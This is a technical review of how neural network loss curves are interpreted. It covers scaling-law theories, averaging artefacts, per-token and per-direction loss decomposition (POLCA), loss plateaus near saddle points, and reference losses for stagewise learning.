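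This is the most detailed test that any of these theories has passed on real language, but it has two weaknesses. Cagnetta and colleagues could not count long contexts directly, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, which means the prediction is not fully independent of the curves it explains. The usable context in their experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than the contexts of current models.

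Exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 are also well below one third. Liu and Gore suggest that the theories describe different periods of training, with the exponent determined by the data early on and by softmax once the model's predictions become confident.

**Random graphs.** Barkeshli and colleagues showed that losses can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by random walks through a network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, with each link from a point equally likely to be chosen. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the transitions between them followed a power law, but the losses did, with exponents averaging 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve gave about 7 times the squared error of a power law for model size and 24 times for data.

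This experiment refutes the argument that a power law in the loss must reflect a power law in the data, but it is not a theory and yields no further predictions about mechanisms. When the researchers trained models on increasingly realistic imitations of language, the size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. This appears to conflict with Liu and Gore's claim that the data does not affect the exponents, although such small models may not have reached the stage of training that Liu and Gore's theory describes.

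Even if skills are discrete, the power law need not come from their frequencies. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes learning as crossing a series of barriers. If tall barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, then the crossing times follow a power law, even though neither assumption contains one.

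### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists argued about averaged learning curves long before researchers found scaling laws for neural networks. In 1956, William Estes warned that one average curve could come from infinitely many kinds of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this warning to people who discover a rule suddenly but at different times. Their average curve looks as if everyone is improving gradually, but it may only reflect the growing number of people who know the rule.

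Animal research has the same difficulty. The review *Slow or sudden* notes that group averages hide how quickly many individual animals go from novice to expert. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam made the point in 2004 with individual records showing that most animals improved abruptly.

The closest parallel to scaling laws is the "power law of practice", which states that people's average response time on a task falls as a power of the amount of practice. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that individuals follow something closer to an exponential curve, in which the remaining room for improvement shrinks by the same proportion with each trial. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) also describes the power law as an artefact of averaging, but in most of the tasks it examined, the data favoured an exponential with a delay before the rapid improvement over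 a plain one.

A short calculation shows how averaging can create a power law. Suppose each person's remaining error after practice time t is e^(−rt), where r is that person's learning rate, and suppose the rates vary across the group with density e^(−r), so that slow learners are more common than fast ones. The group average is

∫₀^∞ e^(−r) e^(−rt) dr = 1/(1 + t)

For large t this is a power law with an exponent of 1, although no individual member of the group follows one. In another group, each member could go from complete failure to complete success in a single jump, with a fraction 1/(1 + t) of them yet to jump at time t. Their average error would also be 1/(1 + t). In both groups it is a tenth at t = 9 and a hundredth at t = 99. No amount of data on average error could distinguish the gradual learners from the sudden ones.

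Averaging can also suggest processes that most individuals don't have. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, trainees tied surgical knots 69 times. A single exponential decline described most individual trainees best, but the group averages fitted a curve with a fast phase and a slow phase. Someone who saw only the averages might have looked for two learning processes.

For a neural network, tokens take the place of people. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can measure every token's loss at every checkpoint as often as they like. But fitting individual curves also carries risks, which *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) compares with those of fitting averages. In a language model, one token may also depend on several skills, so its loss curve can itself be a kind of average. Kangaslahti and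 colleagues therefore developed a way to split the loss on a single token.

### What the fit supports

The measured exponent is uncertain. The Chinchilla paper reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis got 0.37. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, they got an average of 0.41, with most values between 0.3 and 0.6. A measured exponent can count against a theory that predicted a clearly different value in advance. It can't show that a network learns discrete skills, because theories with and without such skills can produce the same exponent.

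A good fit is a reasonable basis for forecasting the loss of a somewhat larger model trained in the same way, but it is not evidence that the larger model will work like the smaller ones. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) fits one power law almost perfectly to all eight Pythia models (R² = 0.9994), yet reports that the relationship between reasoning and truthfulness scores changes across the same models.

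A break in the fit deserves investigation, starting with the fit itself. Michaud and colleagues excluded the largest model they tested because it didn't match the trend, but they had fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes, which leaves out E. A curve that levels off towards E would drift away from such a line at the largest sizes. Amin's fit, which includes E, needed no exclusions. Poor training can also cause a break. Barkeshli and colleagues discarded five Chinchilla runs whose unusually high losses seemed to come from bad optimization. Once researchers have ruled out such causes, a break is a good reason to compare the models on either side of it, but they still have to look inside those models to learn whether a mechanism changed.

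## Splitting the average loss to find hidden changes

Researchers can split the average loss by data, following each token's loss separately. They can also split it by direction in weight space, working out how much the weights' movement along each direction contributed to each change in loss. Splitting by data needs only saved checkpoints and some held-out text. Splitting by direction is harder, but it can separate several changes that affect the same token.

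### One curve per token

Chang, Tu and Bergen (*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, 2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch five times, each with a different random seed and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured each one's loss on the same million held-out tokens.

The five aggregate curves were almost identical. The curves for single tokens were much rougher, with sudden falls and rises, and a token's jumps tended to come at the same point in every run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves.

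Because the runs saw the data in different orders, a jump that recurs in all five can't come from one unusual batch. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after they have learned others. That may be right, but a rare word could also take longer to learn even if it doesn't depend on anything learned earlier. Token frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation in when the models learned a token.

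The models also became worse at predicting some tokens for part of training. Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens whose loss ended very low but had large rises during training. For 92% of them, the loss suddenly rose by more than 1.7 nats, which cut the probability of the correct token to less than a fifth of what it had been, and later recovered.

The paper dates the learning of a token to the moment when its loss is halfway between chance level and its lowest value. This can mislead, because even a token that the model never learns has a lowest value and so gets a date. Of 122 improbable tokens that the models seemed to learn very early, 96% never got more than 5% better than chance.

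The timing of a token's main drop in loss is related to its content. Wang and colleagues found that tokens from books, papers and general web text dropped earliest on average and code latest, and that tokens requiring a longer context dropped later. The shape of the drop is much less informative, since its average was nearly the same in all seven categories of text they compared. If that holds for individual skills, token curves can separate skills only if they are learned at different times.

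Kangaslahti and colleagues ran into this problem when they clustered token loss curves. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and recorded the loss on each of the answer's four digits. Clustering the curves sorted the tokens fairly well by position (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones), but did not pick out the digits that require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. In the best cluster for carrying, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry. If the digits are random, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits need one, so 51.4% is barely better than chance.

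### One curve per direction

The second kind of split starts from Loss Change Allocation, a method from *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) that divides each change in loss among the individual weights. A weight's share is approximately its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) multiplied by the change in the weight. If the slope is −0.5 and the weight increases by 0.01, its share is −0.005 nats. The shares add up to the total change in loss, apart from an error that arises because the slope changes during the step. Lan and colleagues reduced this error by also measuring the slope at the middle and end of each step.

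They found that training is surprisingly wasteful at this level. In one image classifier, only 50.66% of the weights lowered the loss in an average step, and the rest raised it. Individual weights kept switching between lowering and raising the loss. In the same network, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole, on average across ten runs. A single weight therefore seems a poor unit for describing what a network has learned.

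Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced single weights with directions, each a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has four steps.

1. **Choose the directions.** At regular checkpoints, they calculate the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. They take its top eigenvector, which is the direction of greatest curvature, after removing any overlap with the directions they already have. The addition experiment used 50 directions.
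2. **Attribute the changes.** For each token x, each direction b and each pair of successive checkpoints with weights θ_t and θ_(t+1), they calculate

   ΔL_b(x) ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩

The method estimates how a token's loss changes along a direction b by multiplying the slope of that token's loss along b by how far the weights moved along b. Adding up these changes over time gives a "projected loss" curve for every token in every direction. The method then discards directions along which the average projected loss rose during training. For each remaining direction, it discards the tokens whose own projected loss rose and groups the rest with a clustering algorithm that also sets outliers aside.

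Suppose the weights move 0.05 along some direction, and the slope of the loss in that direction is −2 for one token and +1.8 for another. The first token's loss falls by about 0.10 nats and the second's rises by about 0.09. Their average falls by only 0.005 nats, so the aggregate curve barely moves.

The formula assumes that the slope stays constant between checkpoints, but the slope changes fastest in these directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore add a second-order correction, equal to half the curvature times the square of the distance moved. Calculating the curvature for each token would take too long, so they use the curvature for the whole dataset and scale it by how much the token's slope changed compared with the dataset's slope.

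### Carrying in three-digit addition

POLCA found the carrying skill that clustering by ordinary loss had missed. In its best cluster, 97.3% of the tokens involved a carry, and the cluster contained 73.6% of the carry tokens left after removing outliers.

The researchers also gave each cluster a breakthrough time and counted the breakthrough as hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened. None of the clusters based on ordinary loss had a hidden breakthrough, but 35.5% of the POLCA clusters did. The researchers repeated both measurements with several variants of the method.

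| What they clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Loss change allocated to 50 single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA without the second-order correction | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| Full POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

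Random directions have no special connection to carrying, yet in the table they achieve about 85% of the headline improvement from 0.514 to 0.973. This may be partly because POLCA produces more clusters to choose from. Ordinary loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives one for each direction, and the table reports the best cluster from all of them.

The filter may also separate some carries from non-carries before any clustering. If two sums both have 3 and 4 in the tens column, the correct digit is 7 without a carry and 8 with one. A movement that makes 8 more likely will tend to lower the loss on the carry token and raise it on the other, so discarding every token that got worse would leave mostly carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues could check this by reporting the share of carries after the filter alone.

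Random directions did much worse than Hessian directions at finding hidden breakthroughs (0.031 against 0.355). The last column is therefore the main evidence for using the Hessian, and its values depend on what counts as a breakthrough.

### Every curve has a breakthrough

For a curve f and a time window Δ, the paper defines the breakthrough as the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

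This is roughly the point of greatest acceleration, where the change over the next window most exceeds the change over the previous one. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe it as the start of the breakthrough, but for a falling loss, the formula as printed gives the end of the drop. If the loss at successive checkpoints is 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, the formula gives −2 at the last 3, where the drop begins, and +2 at the first 1, where the curve levels off. A drop that began just before step 1,000 and finished just after it could therefore count as hidden.

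A bigger problem is that every curve has a point of greatest acceleration. A loss that halves at every checkpoint (16, 8, 4, 2, 1) has no sudden change, but the formula still gives a breakthrough at 8. Dating tokens that a model never learns has the same weakness. The definition also sets no minimum size. If a curve only fluctuated at random, by similar amounts throughout the 10,000 steps, its greatest acceleration would fall after step 1,000 about nine times in ten.

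So the share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs means little without a null comparison, which shows how many the same analysis finds when there are no real ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test their claims about network internals against such comparisons, though it exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used a standard analysis that detected apparently significant brain activity. The paper lists several interpretability methods that produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

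The random directions are a useful null because they show that POLCA doesn't find late breakthroughs regardless of direction. But they differ from the Hessian directions in more than one way. The loss has much less curvature along a typical random direction, and the weights may not move as far along it. The Hessian directions also come from particular times in training, about nine tenths of them from checkpoints after step 1,000. Choosing a direction because the loss has high curvature along it late in training could make late changes more likely to appear. Shuffling the checkpoints doesn't remove this possibility, since the late checkpoints are still included.

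Three further comparisons would help:

- Run the analysis on artificial smooth curves with the same total fall and the same noise as the real ones, and compare the size of the breakthroughs as well as their timing.
- Choose the directions using only the first 1,000 steps, and see whether late breakthroughs still appear.
- Replace the random directions with ones along which the weights moved equally far.

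None of these requires retraining the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random draws are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because a real result that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21.

### Are high-curvature directions the right ones?

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few directions of highest curvature. This finding suggested that most learning happens in those directions, and it is one of the reasons Kangaslahti and colleagues use the Hessian.

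Later experiments found the opposite. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss stops falling when researchers train a network normally and then restrict its updates to the high-curvature directions. When they instead remove only those directions, the loss falls as it does in normal training. One explanation is that the loss landscape resembles a narrow valley. Random variation between batches keeps pushing the network up the steep sides, which produces large gradients across the valley, but progress comes from moving along the gently sloping floor.

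This weakens the argument for the Hessian, but it doesn't refute POLCA. The experiments restrict training to the directions that are steep at the time, whereas POLCA follows each direction through the whole run. The weights could move steadily along a direction that was steep only briefly. Kangaslahti and colleagues knew about this problem, so they discard directions along which the average loss rose. They consider the best choice of directions an open question.

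A complete set of directions for the addition model would contain more than 9 million, so 50 of them can't account for all of the change in loss. The paper doesn't report what fraction they do account for.

### A small model of English

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 held-out tokens. Clustering by ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. POLCA revealed later ones, including one in predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

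Another direction produced two clusters whose projected losses moved in opposite ways. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, like the second half of "Paris, the capital of France", and the other similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list. A model learning to tell these apart would plausibly get worse at one while getting better at the other, and the average loss would hide much of this.

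English has no answer key, however, so the researchers had to label the clusters themselves. Software tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A cluster got a simple label, such as "one token after punctuation", if one or two tags covered at least 70% of it at any of these four positions. The researchers then read the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre and refined the labels by hand.

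Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many arbitrary groups of tokens would also get a simple label. Random groups are too easy a comparison, because tokens of similar frequency tend to be learned at similar times and may also share a part of speech. A cluster could therefore look grammatical without reflecting any grammatical skill. A fairer test would compare the clusters with groups matched for frequency, using labelers who don't know which groups are the real clusters.

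The labels also describe only part of the data. The filter kept only tokens whose projected loss fell over training. For an average direction, it removed 53% of the tokens in the English experiment and 47% in the addition experiment, and the clustering algorithm then set aside outliers from the rest. Finding out what a direction does to the model would also require looking at the discarded tokens, since they show what got worse.

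### From a direction to a circuit

POLCA would take a lot of storage and computation on a large model. Each direction contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing 50 directions for a model with 7 billion parameters would take 700 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and repeated Hessian calculations. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that directions requiring less computation would be good enough, because the clusters in their comparisons were only slightly less pure. But random directions, which required the least computation of the options they tried, missed nearly all the hidden breakthroughs. Per-token curves are much easier to scale, because a single pass through the model gives the loss on every token of a text.

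Even a perfect split of the loss would identify only a set of tokens, a time and a direction in weight space. That direction usually involves weights from all over the network, so it doesn't show which attention heads or MLPs implement the mechanism. Barez and colleagues treat the components that changed around the time of a transition as candidates for the mechanism, which researchers then have to test.

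To test whether the relevant direction matters specifically for carrying, researchers could first undo the trained addition model's movement along it. If it does, performance should drop much more on sums with carries than on sums without them. Researchers could then ablate the components that the direction changes most and trace how information about the carry passes from one column to the next. Kangaslahti and colleagues' experiments stop before this stage.

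Splitting the loss also can't reveal a component that doesn't yet affect the output. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes networks that learn intermediate steps of a calculation before their loss on the task falls. Ablation later shows that the networks depend on these features, but while the features are forming, there may be no change in loss to split.

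## Plateaus: what can change while the loss stays flat

A flat loss doesn't always mean that features are forming unseen. Four situations produce much the same curve:

- Slow growth near a saddle point. At a saddle point, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, but the loss falls if the weights move far enough in the right direction. Close to such a point, weights can grow many times over and still be too small to matter.
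- A half-built circuit. Some parts of a mechanism exist, but predictions can't improve much until the rest do.
- Cancellation. The model gets better on some data and worse on other data by about the same amount.
- Real stasis. Nothing that could affect the output is changing.

The first three can also occur together.

### Growth from near a saddle point

The smallest model with a plateau of this kind has two weights, a and b, and one number to learn, s. Its output is the product u = ab, and its loss is the squared error L = ½(s − ab)². If training takes very small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

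da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

At a = b = 0 neither weight moves. This is a saddle point, because (for positive s) increasing both weights lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it. Starting from a small value u₀, the time to reach a value u is

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

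Setting u = s/2 gives the half-way time, (1/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.0001, training goes like this:

| Time | u | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| 1.15 | 0.001 | 0.4990 |
| 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 3.51 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| 4.61 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 5.70 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

In the first 1.15 units of time, u grows tenfold and the loss falls by about 0.2%. After 2.31 units, u has grown a hundredfold and the loss has fallen by only 2%. Nearly all of the remaining fall happens between 3.5 and 5.7 units.

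No separate event occurs at the time of the drop. The proportional growth rate of u is 2(s − u), which is highest during the plateau and declines as u approaches s. The loss drops visibly when u, after growing exponentially through the plateau, becomes large enough to affect it.

The length of the plateau depends partly on the starting weights, since every tenfold reduction in u₀ adds 1.15 units of time. It also depends on how the model represents its output. A model with a single weight u instead of a product can fit exactly the same targets, but it has no plateau. It follows du/dt = s − u, so its loss falls fastest at the start, and u gets halfway to s in 0.69 units.

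The product model comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which analysed deep linear networks. The layers of these networks only multiply and add, so each layer's weights multiply those of the next. Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, every mode in a network with one hidden layer follows the equation above. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first.

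This can produce a series of plateaus. For example, two modes with strengths 1 and 0.25, both starting at 0.0001, reach their halfway points at times 4.6 and 15.6. Between those times, the total loss levels off near 0.031 before falling again. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula fairly well. A nonlinear network on the same artificial task did too, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this result probably depends on the problem.

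Researchers now call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training passes close to one saddle point after another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) attributes the plateaus in deep linear networks' loss curves to these saddles. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the framework to convolutional and attention-based networks. However, when *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reviewed the field, nobody had proved that deeper nonlinear networks behave this way throughout training.

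The number of drops in a loss curve can depend on details of the network's design, so it may not match the number of things the network learned. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares two versions of a simplified attention layer. If the layer stores its key and query weight matrices merged into one, the loss has a single sharp drop. If it stores them separately, the network learns one component of the data at a time, with a saddle point before each.

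A network can also learn several components during a single drop in the loss. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) analysed networks with a single output and a target made of several nonlinear components. All the components left the first saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and the inputs.

Rawal and DeWeese also worked out how long the first plateau lasts when r of the layers start with small weights of size ε. With two such layers, the time grows as ln(1/ε), as in the product model. With three or more, it grows as ε^(−(r−2)). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long with two small layers, 10 times with three and 100 times with four. A long plateau may be due only to small starting weights, not to a difficult task.

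### Half-built circuits

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked inside a transformer with one layer and one attention head during a plateau. Each training sequence had 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator and 16 answers. The first answer was a copy of the first number, and each later answer was the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17. Each training step used 256 new sequences, so the training and test losses were practically identical.

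The loss stayed high for many steps and then fell sharply. The researchers measured what share of the network's attention went to the numbers each answer depended on. This share rose gradually over training from near 0 to near 0.8, including a noticeable increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

The arithmetic of the task is part of the reason. A network that has found neither of the two numbers has a loss of 2.83 nats on their sum. If it always finds one of them, it can rule out only one of the 17 possible answers, and its loss falls to 2.77. With both, it can reduce the loss to 0. So a circuit that finds one of the two numbers achieves about 2% of the possible improvement.

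The network's outputs also changed during the plateau. Within about 50 steps, it was giving the same answer in roughly 80% of adjacent positions, and its internal representations of different positions had become nearly parallel. Both tendencies then weakened while the loss was still almost flat. The network got the first answer right early, since this only required copying.

To test whether attention was slowing training, Gopalani and Hu changed its strength. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau last much longer. They also copied the embeddings and attention weights from a fully trained network, froze them, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch, and the plateau essentially disappeared. Copying the trained MLP, or the embeddings and output layer, made little difference.

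These experiments are good evidence that the plateau occurred because the network learned attention slowly, but they don't explain why it did. Attention multiplies keys by queries, much as the small model multiplies a by b, so the network may have been escaping a saddle point too. But Gopalani and Hu note that existing theories of how transformers escape saddle points assume simplified attention and starting weights close to zero.

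They found the same near-parallel representations, one symptom of the small network's plateau, in language models. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between positions rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The researchers didn't test whether these models were building circuits without any effect on their loss.

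Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied a more realistic task in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of these people. They then tested it on reworded biographies of the same people, measuring the loss only on the words that gave the attributes.

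The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the lowest level possible without knowledge of particular people, before falling again as the model learned individual facts. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

To find out what was forming during the plateau, the researchers saved checkpoints of one model, then trained a second model from scratch using a checkpoint's attention patterns in place of its own. Patterns from later in the plateau let the second model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the second model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because the first model was attending to the type of attribute at those steps and neglecting the person's name. Attention to names increased throughout the plateau.

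Zucchet and colleagues propose that this attention circuit has to form before the rest of the network can store facts efficiently. When the model gets a birthplace wrong, training has to adjust how it processes the name. Without attention linking the birthplace to the name, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words.

They also consider a statistical explanation, that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The near-proportional effect of the number of people supports this, because each person appears less often in a larger population. The two explanations are compatible, since the model may need the repeated biographies mainly to learn that names matter. That would explain why borrowed attention patterns remove the plateau even for a model that has seen no biographies.

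The same idea may apply to networks without attention. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work on networks that learn to determine whether a few relevant bits in a long string contain an odd or even number of ones. Before the sudden improvement, the training signals for relevant and irrelevant bits gradually diverge, with no visible effect on the loss. Networks can also make progress while test accuracy is flat before grokking.

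### Gains on some tokens, losses on others

A language model's loss rarely goes completely flat, but its decline slows abruptly early in training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call this loss deceleration. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines, the second much less steep. In eight models with 14 million to 7 billion parameters, the bend came between steps 3,700 and 6,000. After the bend, each doubling of the training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 3.6% in the largest.

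There are two ways for the average to slow down. The losses on individual tokens could change less, or they could change just as much but in opposite directions. To separate these, Mircea and colleagues compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t, and wrote the change in the average as

|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

M is the average absolute change in loss per token. D is the fraction of this change that cancels out, so it is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the increases and decreases balance exactly.

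During the slowdown, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of 10. Most of the slowdown therefore came from cancellation. With M at 0.5 and D at 0.95, improvements add about 0.26 nats to the average gain and deteriorations subtract about 0.24, leaving a net gain of 0.025.

Mircea and colleagues trace the cancellation to opposed gradients: a weight change that would lower the loss on one token would raise it on another. They call this zero-sum learning. In support of their account, they found that after the slowdown, a first-order estimate based on the gradients predicted the actual changes in token losses well.

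However, opposed gradients don't necessarily indicate a problem with training. If a phrase has two equally common continuations, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5, and any adjustment that favours one makes the other less likely. More generally, the average gradient is zero at any minimum of the loss, so the gradients of individual tokens must cancel there. A high D is therefore partly a sign that the model has little left to gain. Random fluctuations in token losses can also raise D, although comparing step t with step 2t reduces this effect.

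D also contains no information about circuits. Mircea and colleagues call zero-sum learning a mechanistic explanation, but the mechanism they mean is the interaction between training examples. To learn whether one circuit was replacing another, researchers would have to identify which tokens the model got worse at predicting and examine the components that handle them. They could start with cases like the noun phrases that moved in opposite ways in Kangaslahti and colleagues' experiment.

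### Real stasis

In the product model, weights of exactly zero never move. If u starts at 10⁻²⁰ instead, it reaches half of its target at time 23, but until time 20 the loss stays within half a percent of the loss with zero weights. No realistic measurement of the loss at time 10 could distinguish the two cases, but measuring u on a logarithmic scale would.

Researchers can show that a network isn't static during a plateau by finding a change and showing that it matters later, as in the attention experiments. Showing that a network is static is harder. Fixed weights would be enough to show this, but weights usually keep moving, and the movement may be irrelevant. Weights can drift without changing the network's outputs, and the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how degenerate the loss landscape is around them, can change while the loss is flat. Tests that find no progress may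 have measured the wrong quantities.

### What the height of a plateau can rule out

So far, the flatness of the curve has revealed very little. Its height can be much more informative, because researchers can sometimes calculate the lowest loss a particular strategy could reach.

A bigram predictor looks only at the previous token, so whatever mechanism it uses, its loss can't be lower than the entropy of the next token given the previous one. If a model's loss on the same data is lower than this entropy, the model must be using more than the previous token. Unlike most inferences from a loss curve, this one can be proved without looking inside the network.

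Nobody knows the true entropy of real text, but we can compute exactly the lowest loss that any fixed bigram table can reach on a given test text. We count how often each token follows each other token in that text and use those frequencies as predictions. A table built from the training text would not give this limit, since some other bigram table might do better on the test text. The method becomes less useful as the context gets longer. Most sequences of ten tokens occur only once in a test set, so the table would predict nearly every next token perfectly, and the limit would be close to zero.

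A loss lower than a strategy can achieve on its own shows only that the model doesn't use that strategy for every token. For example, a model below the bigram limit might still use bigrams for 95% of tokens, and the loss doesn't show how it predicts the rest.

A loss that merely equals the limit is much weaker evidence, because models outside the class can have the same loss. Suppose a model has to predict an attribute with 100 equally common values. If it knows nothing about individuals, its lowest possible average loss is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. A model that knows a tenth of the people perfectly would have the same average if its loss on everyone else were 5.12 nats, which means giving the right answer a probability of 0.6%, compared with 1% for blind guessing. Overconfidence could cause this, and Zucchet and colleagues found that their model became overconfident about unfamiliar people as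 soon as it started learning facts. They also measured the model's accuracy during the plateau, and it was close to zero, which is how they could tell that the model knew almost nothing.

A match between a plateau's height and the loss of a known strategy can still suggest what a model is doing. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one, with new probabilities for every sequence. The models first treated all tokens as equally likely, then based their predictions on how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and finally on which tokens had followed which. The paper also presents evidence that the intermediate solution may delay the final one. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), a model learning to fill in missing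 entries of a matrix copied the masked input until its loss suddenly dropped. The researchers discovered this by examining the model's predictions, which is a good way to check any strategy suggested by a plateau's height.

The most thorough use of reference losses so far is *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026). Parley trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar has three levels of rules, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols chosen from the eight on the level below. The test sentences used only three-way splits, so each had 27 tokens.

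Local context in this grammar is ambiguous. The last three tokens may come from one three-way rule, or the last two may come from a two-way rule while the token before them belongs to something else. The best possible predictor resolves the ambiguity with the inside-outside algorithm. The inside pass works up from the tokens to find which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the sentence, and the outside pass works back down to reject candidates that don't fit the surrounding context.

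Because Parley designed the grammar, he could calculate a reference loss for each stage of understanding. His formulas give approximately these values:

| What the predictor uses | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.08 |
| The last two tokens, unsure which kind of rule applies | 1.21 |
| The last two tokens, certain of a three-way rule | 0.69 |
| Two levels of the grammar | 0.35 |
| All three levels | 0.26 |

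The third value is ln 2, because on average two tokens are compatible with the preceding pair. Uncertainty about the rule adds another 0.52. The transformers' loss fell in stages that corresponded to these values.

A loss below 0.69 on the test sentences rules out any predictor that uses only the last two tokens. This holds even though 0.69 is an approximation, because the exact limit is higher. The approximation replaces a varying number of compatible tokens with its average, which lowers the calculated loss.

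The drop from 1.21 to 0.69 is harder to interpret. Parley's explanation is that the model has learned to recognise real three-way rules from earlier context. But a predictor that ignored earlier context and always assumed a three-way rule would also reach 0.69 on these test sentences, although it would do badly on the mixed sentences used in training. Another possible shortcut is to identify sentences made entirely of three-way splits by their lack of padding, since only they are long enough to fill the input window.

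Parley therefore also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the hidden grammatical symbols from the activations at four checkpoints. At the 0.69 stage, the probes could identify the symbol behind the second-to-last group of three tokens, but not the one before it, as his explanation predicts. Knowing the identified symbol could not yet lower the loss below 0.69, so the model was already representing information it would need only later.

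Parley also trained models only on sentences with three-way splits. They reached nearly the same final loss on the test sentences as the models trained on mixed sentences, but they organised the computation differently. In a three-layer model trained on three-way splits, each layer's output was enough to make the best prediction for one more level of the grammar. The models trained on mixed sentences, which had six or twelve layers, worked out the hidden symbols in the first half of the network and refined the prediction in the second half, much like the two passes of the inside-outside algorithm. The final loss is evidence that both kinds of model use all three levels of the grammar, but it can't show which computation each performs.

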